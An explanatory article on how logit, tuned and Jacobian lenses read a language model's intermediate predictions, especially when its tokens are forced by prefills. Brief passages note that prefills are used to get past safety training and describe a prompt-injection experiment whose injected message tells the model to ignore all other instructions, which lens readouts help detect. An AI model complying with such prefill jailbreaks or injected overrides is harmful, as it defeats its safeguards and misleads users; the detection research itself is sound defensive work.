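# Reading a language model's internal predictions when its words are forced: the logit lens and learned lenses

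## How a language model predicts, and what it means to force its tokens

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. To generate text, the program running the network picks one of these, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. A user or researcher can instead put their own words in the model's half of a conversation, including words the model would almost never have produced, and the model continues from there.

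Researchers have built tools called lenses that translate a language model's intermediate computations into ranked lists of words. They can use a lens to compare what the model computes with what someone made it say. Whether a difference shows that the model believes one thing and says another depends on how the model makes predictions and on what changes when a person supplies the words.

### From text to a prediction

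Language models work on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. The blog post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, uses GPT-2 as its example. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, most of them English words. For each token in the text, the network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 with 1,558 million parameters has 48 layers, and its vectors have 1,600 numbers each.

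Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result to it. The vector is therefore a running total of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each token position has its own residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

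Each layer has two parts. Attention takes information from the residual streams of other positions and adds it to the current one, and it is the only part that moves anything between positions. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. For a single position, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step at layer ℓ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

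After the last layer, L, the model normalizes the vector (LN below, essentially a rescaling) and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This yields one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

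Only the gaps between logits matter. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

In the formula, the vector at position t gives the prediction for the token at position t+1. In the text "Mercury is a", for example, the vector at "a" gives the probabilities for the token after "a". To find what the model would have put in place of a given word, one has to look at the position before it, because the last layer at the word's own position already predicts the next word.

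A base model has only learned to predict text in this way, from a large fixed collection of documents. Developers usually make it into a post-trained model by training it further to act as an assistant, with example answers, human or automated preferences between answers, or rewards for solving tasks. Chat products run on post-trained models and wrap each message in a template that labels it as coming from the system, the user or the assistant.

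### What changes when someone else picks the token

The network performs the same computation whether the model or an experimenter chose the tokens. It receives each token as an entry number in the vocabulary. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) writes the logits as a function of the prompt and the tokens so far, with no argument for who chose those tokens. If an experimenter supplies exactly the token that the model would have picked, the intervention leaves no trace in the network.

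A forced token is one that someone else places in the context where the model would otherwise have chosen its own. It differs from a chosen token only in how likely it was. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.95 has a surprisal of 0.05 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6 nats.

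When a model samples its own tokens, their average surprisal equals the entropy of its predictions, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, which measures how widely the probability is spread. The average surprisal of forced tokens can be higher or lower than this. Forcing a token to which the model gave a low probability also tends to make it less certain about the next one. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) kept a context fixed, appended a single token from a chosen rank in the model's distribution, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The relative change in entropy rose roughly linearly with the token's excess surprisal, which is its surprisal minus the entropy of the distribution it was chosen from.

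A chat template marks the role of each message, not who wrote it. Text that a researcher inserts in the assistant's turn (a prefill) therefore has the same header as text the model generated. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same texts in an assistant, a user or a system message and compared the internal vectors. In 13 of 25 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the vectors for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. When asked who had written the message, one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 under the assistant header and at most 0.07 under the others. Because the wording was identical, the header alone caused this difference.

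The model's computations from before the forced token also survive. Attention reads only from the current position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. A token at position t+1 therefore cannot change any vector at position t or before. The prediction that the forced token overrode remains one position back, where later positions can read it through attention, and this makes it possible to compare the prediction with the forced token.

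Those earlier vectors can hold information about more than one token. *Future Lens* (2023) tries to predict several upcoming tokens from a single hidden vector, and according to Asvin G. and Lindsey's summary, that vector already contains information about tokens two or three steps ahead. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trains probes, small predictors that take internal vectors as input, to predict properties of a whole response before the model starts producing it. According to the same summary, these probes can recover properties such as the length of the answer, the choice in a multiple-choice question and the confidence the model will express.

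There is some causal evidence that, in at least one setting, a model uses what it computed before it began to write. A probe alone can't show this, because it can recover information the model doesn't use. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored attention entries at the user's tokens with entries from a different prompt, leaving the answer itself unchanged. This changed the model's later judgment of whether someone had prefilled its answer.

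### Where the forced words can stand

The common case is a prefill, a run of forced tokens at the start of the model's own turn or inside it, which the model then continues. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers who use Claude models, gives an example in which the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and the programmer starts the reply with "The best answer is (". The first token the model produces itself is then almost certain to be a letter. Programmers have long used prefills for routine purposes like this. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends them for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role play.

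Forced text can stand in several places, and the place matters for what an experiment can show:

- At the start of the visible answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, supply about the first 25 words and cut them off in the middle of a sentence, so that the model has to finish somebody else's clause.
- In a reasoning trace, the working-out that many recent models write before they answer. Wang and colleagues again stop mid-sentence. The model still has room to reason before it commits itself, and can change course there.
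- In an earlier turn. The experimenter invents a complete past reply, adds a new user message, and lets the model write a fresh turn. The model has no sentence to finish, only a record of having taken a position. This takes no special access, since a program that calls a chat model usually sends the whole conversation each time, the assistant's past messages included.
- In plain text with no chat format. There are no turns here, so every supplied token sits where the model could have gone on by itself. Researchers who work with base models mostly use this form.

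Not every developer still allows all of this. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject a request that ends in a partly written assistant message, and the API also rejects edited reasoning blocks in the latest assistant message. These limits affect behavioural tests more than lens experiments, because a lens needs the model's internal vectors. Outside researchers can get those only from open-weight models, and whoever runs such a model can supply any token at any position.

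### The model's own text and other text

Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it, and off-policy if it came from another source, such as a person, a web page or another model. The "policy" is the model's rule for choosing tokens, a term from reinforcement learning. A prefill is normally off-policy. The text the model generates after it is on-policy, though it follows a beginning that the model did not generate.

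Whether text is on-policy depends on the context as well as on the words. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model to describe haggis and kept the first few tokens of its reply, "Haggis is". This opening is on-policy after that request. They then put it after a vaguer prompt, "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", which made it off-policy because the model would usually have named another food. In all eight topic areas they tried, the post-trained model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher in the second setting. In the base model, it was lower. They suggest that a base model has no topic set beforehand, so forcing one only narrows the possible continuations.

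Post-trained models differ from base models on this point more generally. Meta's post-trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. But the web text also differed from the chat replies in style and came without a template. A fairer test used replies from five models to the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama showed almost no such gap.

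Asvin G. and Lindsey also followed one model, OLMo-3 32B, through the stages of its post-training. After the developers trained it on example answers, the advantage for its own text appeared only under the assistant header. After they trained it on preferences between answers, the advantage also appeared in the user's turn and in text with no template. All these models are well behind the current frontier, but the results are a reason for caution with any lens experiment on forced text. A post-trained model in the middle of somebody else's sentence is in a somewhat unusual state, and may behave differently than it does when it chooses its own words.

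### Why researchers force tokens

One reason to force a model's tokens is to test behaviour that rarely occurs unprompted. In what Wang and colleagues call misalignment-continuation evaluations, the earlier assistant turns describe seriously harmful actions, and the evaluators check whether the model continues them. It is difficult to get a model to start such actions by itself, so the evaluators write those turns for it. People who try to break a model's safety training also use prefills, because a model that would refuse a request may go along with it once its answer has begun.

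Forcing also keeps the wording the same across conditions. Without forcing, a model may write different text under each condition, and the different words alone could cause a difference between its internal vectors. Li and colleagues could attribute their result to the role header because everything else in the message was the same. Lens experiments on forced text rely on the same control.

A third use of forced tokens is to study introspection, meaning here a model's reports about its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced a random word such as "bread" as the reply so that it would not match the model's own choice. When asked afterwards whether they had meant to say it, the models typically called it an accident. They more often accepted the word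 as intended when Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the forced word. This effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Forcing tokens can make a model that prefers option A begin its answer with option B. Wang and colleagues give an innocuous example. When asked to choose between indie games and blockbuster games, Claude Opus 4.5 answers "Indie games". "Prefers" here means only that the model makes the same choice in all seven rewordings of the question. The researchers start its answer with a passage praising blockbusters. In their illustration, the model finishes the paragraph in the same spirit and then, below a dividing line, writes that it would lean toward indie games.

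Suppose that it had stopped after the first paragraph. Just before the answer began, the network had computed a prediction that favoured indie games, and nothing forced afterwards could change that prediction. During the forced passage, the network may compute only how an argument for blockbusters continues. Or its intermediate layers may keep ranking "indie" highly while its last layers predict words that fit the forced text. The visible text could be the same in both cases, but a lens might tell them apart. Even if the lens does show "indie", it would still be unclear whether the model in any sense believes that indie games are the better choice, or whether the word is only left over from the earlier prediction.

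## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies a model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual-stream vector after an earlier layer. This is possible because the vector has the same length at every layer. At layer ℓ, the readout is

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top few. Doing this for every layer and position gives a grid of words, with the text along one side and the layers along the other. For the model forced to praise blockbuster games, the grid would show whether "indie" still ranks highly at any layer. The method involves no training, so researchers can use it immediately on any model whose internal vectors they can access.

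The last vector is the sum of the vector at layer ℓ and whatever the later layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum of the remaining layers' contributions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as setting those contributions to zero. The readout is therefore the prediction the model would make if it stopped at layer ℓ. It is informative only if the later layers refine an existing prediction rather than build one from scratch.

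### What the logit lens shows in GPT-2

The pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* and tried it on the abstract of the paper that presented GPT-3. The earliest layers of GPT-2 sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and still later ones gave better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers ranked "enormous" and "massive" highest, which fit the sentence, although the abstract continues with "autoregressive". After "an aut", they ranked "oreceptor" highest, while later layers ranked the correct "oregressive" highest. Usually, the model's final top token was already near the top by the middle of the network.

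Readouts from early layers also looked very little like the input. The readout after the first layer was usually already closer to the final output than to the input word, though some input words, such as "plasma", kept a fairly high rank through many layers.

A word's absence from a logit lens readout is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. In one example, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short text that mentions one thing people can mean by "plasma" and then repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". At the position just before the second "plasma", the model correctly predicted the word, but it became the lens's top prediction only in the last few layers. The model must have kept some record of the earlier "plasma" to copy it, but the lens at this position did not show that record until those layers.

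nostalgebraist was open about this limit, and expected the vectors to hold other information that nobody can see by looking at scores over tokens. The post describes the readouts as what GPT "believes" after each step, with the quotation marks.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies lenses to models trained on protein sequences and finds that, as with English text, the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer. The later layers mostly adjust how confident the model is.

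### Why intermediate layers are readable

It is not obvious that this should work. One could build a network that computes the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotates its vector arbitrarily at every layer, with each layer first undoing the previous rotation. No information would be lost, but the unembedding would give gibberish at every layer except the last.

nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 is not like this. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a layer that does nothing leaves the vector as it was, and a change of coordinates would take extra work. Developers also usually train these models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over one large change. Together these push the network to use roughly the same coordinates throughout and to move towards its answer bit by bit.

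Belrose and colleagues tested this idea of gradual refinement on Pythia 6.9B, an open model. If each layer improves the prediction a little, what it adds should point in the direction that lowers the prediction error. In every layer, what was added agreed with that direction at least 95% of the time. The agreement was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in size, but far stronger than between random vectors with that many dimensions. When they removed the layers one at a time, only the first was crucial. Removing any other barely raised the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average surprisal and measures how badly it predicts text.

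### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works much worse on some other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers, the top token is often the input word. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to make the method work on GPT-Neo by running the vector through the model's last layer before unembedding it, but this only partly helped.

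Belrose and colleagues trace these failures to two problems. One is representational drift, meaning that the network encodes the same information differently at different depths. They measured how the numbers in the residual-stream vector vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B. This pattern became less similar the further apart two layers were, and it often changed sharply at the final layer, the only one the unembedding is made for. A few dimensions with very large variance make the problem worse. Two of these appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the vector from then on.

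The other problem is bias. If the later layers add something that is not zero on average, then leaving it out shifts every readout in the same way, and some tokens get too much probability regardless of the text. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large amount of text, did the same for the model's real output, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. KL divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p, and is zero if they are identical:

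$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

The logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differ by 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias at a middle layer is hundreds of times larger than the difference between those two models.

Bias also undermines the description of the readouts as a belief that the model revises layer by layer. A rational agent that expected its belief to move in a particular direction would already have moved it. But logit-lens readouts move predictably, because a token that the lens generally underrates tends to become more probable in later layers. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the sequence of readouts can't be interpreted as a belief that responds to new evidence. A lens without bias would remove this objection, but it would not show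 that the readouts are beliefs.

### How the tuned lens works

The tuned lens corrects both problems by changing the vector before the unembedding. Each layer gets its own matrix $A_\ell$ and its own constant vector $b_\ell$, which Belrose and colleagues together call a translator:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The matrix converts from the coordinates of layer ℓ to those of the last layer, which deals with drift. The constant stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, which deals with bias. Training goes as follows:

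1. Freeze the model, so that none of its own weights can change. Start with $A_\ell$ as the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged and with $b_\ell$ at zero, which makes the tuned lens identical to the logit lens.
2. Run ordinary text through the model. At each position, record the vector at layer ℓ and the probabilities the model finally gives.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the final probabilities and the lens's readout.
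4. Adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make this divergence smaller on average, and repeat with new text.

In symbols, training looks for

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}(h_\ell)\big) \right]$$

Belrose and colleagues ran 250 such steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or around 65 million tokens in total. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

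The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the actual next word in the text. A lens trained to predict the actual next word could improve by learning facts about English that the model has not learned, and its readout would then no longer describe the model. Keeping the model's unembedding also makes the lens small. In the version of GPT-2 with vectors of 1,600 numbers, each layer's translator matrix has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would have about 80 million.

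The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family that Belrose and colleagues compared, and much lower bias. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives the gain layer by layer for a 12-layer model, as the share of 204,800 tokens for which the top token of the readout was the one that actually came next:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
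| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The choice of lens does not always matter, however. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares models on yes/no questions, replaced the logit lens with tuned lenses and found no sign of a significant effect on the results. This check was small, with 100 prompts and a single training run.

Experiments on forced text often use a post-trained model, and a lens trained on raw web text might not suit it. Belrose and colleagues tested this by training a tuned lens on the base model LLaMA 13B and using it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On a dataset of assistant conversations, the LLaMA lens did as well as one trained on Vicuna. On web-style text, it was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the Vicuna-trained lens. This result may not hold for newer chat models, which go through much heavier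 post-training than Vicuna did.

### Whether the lens and the model use the same information

A trained lens can use patterns in the vector that correlate with a certain output but that the model does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the residual stream whose erasure changed the lens's readout the most. They erased a direction by replacing the vector's component along it with the average value over the dataset. They then searched for the next most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Finally, they erased the same directions inside the model, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's output changed.

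At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions examined was important to the lens but unimportant to the model. However, the model was sensitive to more directions than the lens was, since erasing even those with the least effect on the readout changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. A tuned-lens readout therefore probably reflects something the model uses, but may not show everything it uses.

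A direction could still matter to both the readout and the final output but push them towards different words. To test this on Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced their contents at one token with those from another, randomly chosen text. They then compared the resulting changes in the readout and the final output. The changes agreed more at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. In late layers, then, an intervention that makes "dog" more likely in the readout tends to make it more likely in the output, but this is less reliable in early layers.

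### Detecting an attack from the sequence of readouts

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker inserts an instruction into the model's input. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They then gave these numbers to standard outlier detectors trained only on normal prompts.

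The table below gives results on five of the tasks for one of the two detectors, local outlier factor. A score of 1 means the detector always rated a prompt with an injection as more unusual than one without, and 0.5 is chance. The baseline measures how unusual the vector itself is at a middle layer, without using a lens.

| Task | Model's accuracy without and with the attack | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
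|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 67.1%, 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 82.9%, 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.8%, 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 43.5%, 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 95.5%, 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Detection with the tuned lens was perfect or nearly so on five of the nine tasks, and usually better than with the logit lens. Forcing something unusual into a model's context can clearly change the sequence of its readouts, but the lens may not be needed to detect this, since the baseline did as well or better on all but one task. The detectors also respond only to prompts that are unusual in some way, and do not show whether the model "disagrees" with the injected instruction. The injected text was part of the prompt, whereas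 a prefill is part of the model's own turn.

The lenses have also been used to study how difficult a question is. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers a model needs before its top answer stops changing, and compared this with how late in training the model settled on its answer to the same question. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between the two was positive in all eleven tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was weaker in eight of the eleven, and negative in two of those eight. Estimates of the layer at which a model "decided" something would differ considerably between the two lenses.

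### The cost of training a lens on the output

The tuned lens's training objective has a drawback for studying hidden disagreement, because it rewards every layer's readout for matching the final output. Suppose a model has to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". A readout of "Mars" halfway through the layers would be informative, but training penalizes it because the model's output at that position is "red". The translator instead learns to use any clue in the vector that the answer will be "red".

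*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares lenses on such a prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbering the model's layers from 0 to 100. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and meaningless word fragments below layer 58.

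Gurnee and colleagues then assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was neither in the text nor the next word. The tuned lens recovered these concepts less often than the logit lens, which needs no training, and in two of the sets it recovered almost none. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a line break, so anticipating the output revealed nothing useful about the concept. The researchers were comparing both lenses with their own method, the Jacobian lens, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the tendency they describe is what one would expect from the way the tuned lens is trained.

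Although the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, its readouts from intermediate layers can be more accurate than that output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used sequences from a known random process, for which one can calculate the correct next-token probabilities. Readouts from intermediate layers came closer to these probabilities than the model's own output did. In *Darkness Visible*, the correct next token ranked first in at least one layer's tuned-lens readout for 47% of tokens, but in the final output for only 39%. So for roughly 8% of tokens, an earlier readout was right and the model's prediction was wrong. Some of these must be lucky hits, because a dozen layers with different guesses have more chances to be right than a single one.

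In the video game example, the model will mostly predict words that praise blockbusters in the middle of the forced passage. A tuned lens will tend to show those words at early layers, whether or not "indie" is also present in the vector. Readouts that match the forced text throughout are therefore weak evidence that the model's internal predictions never differed from it. A readout of "indie" deserves more weight, because the lens's training favors the blockbuster words.

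### Frequent words in the early layers

The top token at an early layer may reflect how common that token is in general, rather than an early prediction that later layers revise or suppress. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) cut off Wikipedia passages at random points, had four open-weight models predict the next token, and recorded the tuned lens's top token at each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, such as "the" and punctuation marks, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

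At the first layers, the model has gathered little of the context, so its best guess is a common word. By the final layer, the model had replaced about 80% of the first-layer guesses that were among the ten most frequent tokens, and nearly all of those outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine".

But the guess may come from the lens. Suppose that a vector held nothing a translator could use. The lens would have to give the same readout $q$ every time, and training would choose the one with the lowest average divergence from the model's output. That turns out to be the average of the outputs themselves:

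$$\arg\min_q \; \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, q) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ p_{\text{final}} \right]$$

The top tokens of this average are the most common words in the language. Gurnee and colleagues found something very close to this case in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The translator matrices there had almost no effect, and without the constant $b_\ell$ the tuned lens gave nearly the same readouts as the logit lens. Since the constant is the same for every text, they conclude that the tuned lens's readouts at these layers don't depend on the input.

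Gupta and colleagues considered whether their lens might favour frequent words. They showed that the average probability it gives each token matches the average in the model's final output. But training aims for exactly this match, so a lens whose output didn't depend on the input would also show it. In a stronger check, they trained a new lens in which the word "the" had only a thousandth of its usual influence on training. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers, which makes it less likely that the result comes merely from the word's frequency in the training data. They also point out that all layers have the same training objective, yet frequent words dominate only in the early ones. This fits their view, but it could also happen if the lens defaults to common words wherever it can decode little from a layer.

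The logit lens gives nearly the opposite result for the same layers, with mostly rare tokens at the top. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to its inability to decode early layers, which is probably right. Still, the same vector yields "the" with the tuned lens and an obscure word fragment with the logit lens, and neither is a good candidate for the model's initial prediction. Removing the constant from the tuned lens in their four models would show how much it contributes to the pattern of common tokens.

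The same doubt applies to their finding that the model predicts easy words earlier. When the model's final prediction was a determiner such as "the" or "a", that word first reached the top of the readout around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives got there at about layer 20. A lens that shows "the" by default would produce a similar gap, since it would be right from the start whenever the model goes on to predict "the".

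Readouts from the middle of the network have better support. On multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the possible answers (A, B, C and D, for instance) move to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and that the later layers choose between them. To test this without a lens, they ran the model on a question with answers A to D and replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative". The model still answered with a letter when they did this early in the network, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it late. The tuned lens correctly predicted where this switch would occur in three of the four models. It failed for Llama3-8B, where the word "neutral" ranked highly in the middle layers although it was not one of the answers.

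Even in these layers, a word's high rank may not reflect the question. In the sentiment task, Pythia-6.9B on average ranked "positive" above "negative" until the last layer. A researcher who forces such a model to call a film review negative and then finds "positive" halfway through the network would have to check how often it appears there without forcing.

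## The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last one, and the tuned lens learns to anticipate the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to try to avoid both problems. They measured how a small change to the vector at one layer affects the model's final vectors, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts.

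### How the lens works

A small change to one number in the residual-stream vector at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and slightly changes the final vector at that position. It also changes the final vectors at later positions, because attention reads from earlier ones. For a pair of positions t and t', the Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final vector at t' changes when number j of the layer-ℓ vector at t changes.

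The J-lens uses one average Jacobian for each layer:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The average runs over prompts, over the positions t in each prompt, and over every position t' from t onward. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, taken from text similar to the model's original training data. The lens then replaces all layers after ℓ with this one matrix and applies the model's own normalization and unembedding:

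$$\text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The J-lens matrix is computed from the model's weights and the sample of text, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output. The J-lens also has no constant vector like the tuned lens's $b_\ell$, which was responsible for most of that lens's early readouts. It is still an approximation, because a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes and the lens applies it to the whole vector.

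If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, the formula becomes that of the logit lens. The final vector is the vector at layer ℓ plus whatever the later layers add, so for a single position the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial \Delta_{k,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The identity is the part of the change that the residual stream carries straight to the end, and the sum is the later layers' response to the change. The logit lens keeps only the identity, while the J-lens keeps the average of both and adds the effects on later positions, which depend entirely on attention. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the two lenses agree at the last layer, since no later layers remain.

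### Averaging over texts and later positions

In a single prompt, a concept's effect on the output depends on what the model is using it for. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a little more "spider" in the vector makes "8" more likely. In a text about house pests, it might make "web" more likely instead. Averaging over many texts weakens the effects specific to each one and keeps what they have in common, which for "spider" should mostly be a higher chance of saying "spider". Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe a readout as a list of words that the vector disposes the model to say, on average across contexts.

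Because the lens includes later positions, a word can appear in the readout even if it is unlikely to come next. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it already retrieves "basketball" and other facts, such as "Chicago", at the word "Jordan". The next word will almost certainly not be "basketball", but a little more "basketball" in the vector at "Jordan" makes the word more likely a few tokens later.

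Most of the lens's measured advantage seems to come from these later positions. Nanda notes that versions limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in the original tests, though the researchers found them easier to read in earlier layers.

This is useful for studying forced text. In the video game example, "indie" could appear in a J-lens readout during the forced praise for blockbusters if something in the vector makes the model more likely to output it a few sentences later. The length of the texts used to compute the lens limits how far ahead these effects can be. With sequences of 128 tokens, the average includes effects at most 127 tokens ahead.

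Nanda also explains why a Jacobian should skip to the answer less often than a trained lens. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to trigger the processing that later layers use to derive an answer from a concept.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 100 and divide them into three bands. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they usually contain recognizable concepts, many of them neither in the text nor about to appear in it. The researchers call these the workspace layers, after a theory in neuroscience that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to many processes in the brain. In the last few layers, the readout becomes a prediction of the next token.

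In one example, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes also appeared. In the final layers, the readout switched to "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing. In another example, they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the readout first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

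Several statistics change at roughly the same layers. At layer 38, the scores become concentrated on a few tokens, and the same word starts to rank first across neighbouring positions. Near layer 92, the top-ranked word persists less across positions, and agreement with the model's next token rises steeply.

All of these statistics come from the lens, so the early noise could mean either that the lens fails in those layers or that they don't yet contain anything for it to read. To look for a boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the input vectors of two countries. At each layer, they measured where the resulting vector lay between the vectors from the two unblended versions. In the early layers, it moved gradually as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about layer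 38 onward, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This suggests that something in the model does change at this depth, but the researchers leave open whether the earlier layers contain concepts that the lens can't read.

Gurnee and colleagues report that they cannot interpret the top tokens at some positions and workspace layers, and they have not measured how often this happens.

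### How much of the vector the lens accounts for

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream given by the token's row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. A token scores highly if the model's residual stream vector has a large component in that direction. Because there are many more tokens than dimensions, adding up enough J-lens vectors could produce almost any vector, so such a reconstruction wouldn't show which concepts are active.

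Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, and only positive amounts of each. A search algorithm picks the combination that comes closest to the model's actual vector. They call this combination the J-space component, and the rest of the vector is the remainder. In the workspace layers, about 25 J-lens vectors typically improve the match more than random directions would.

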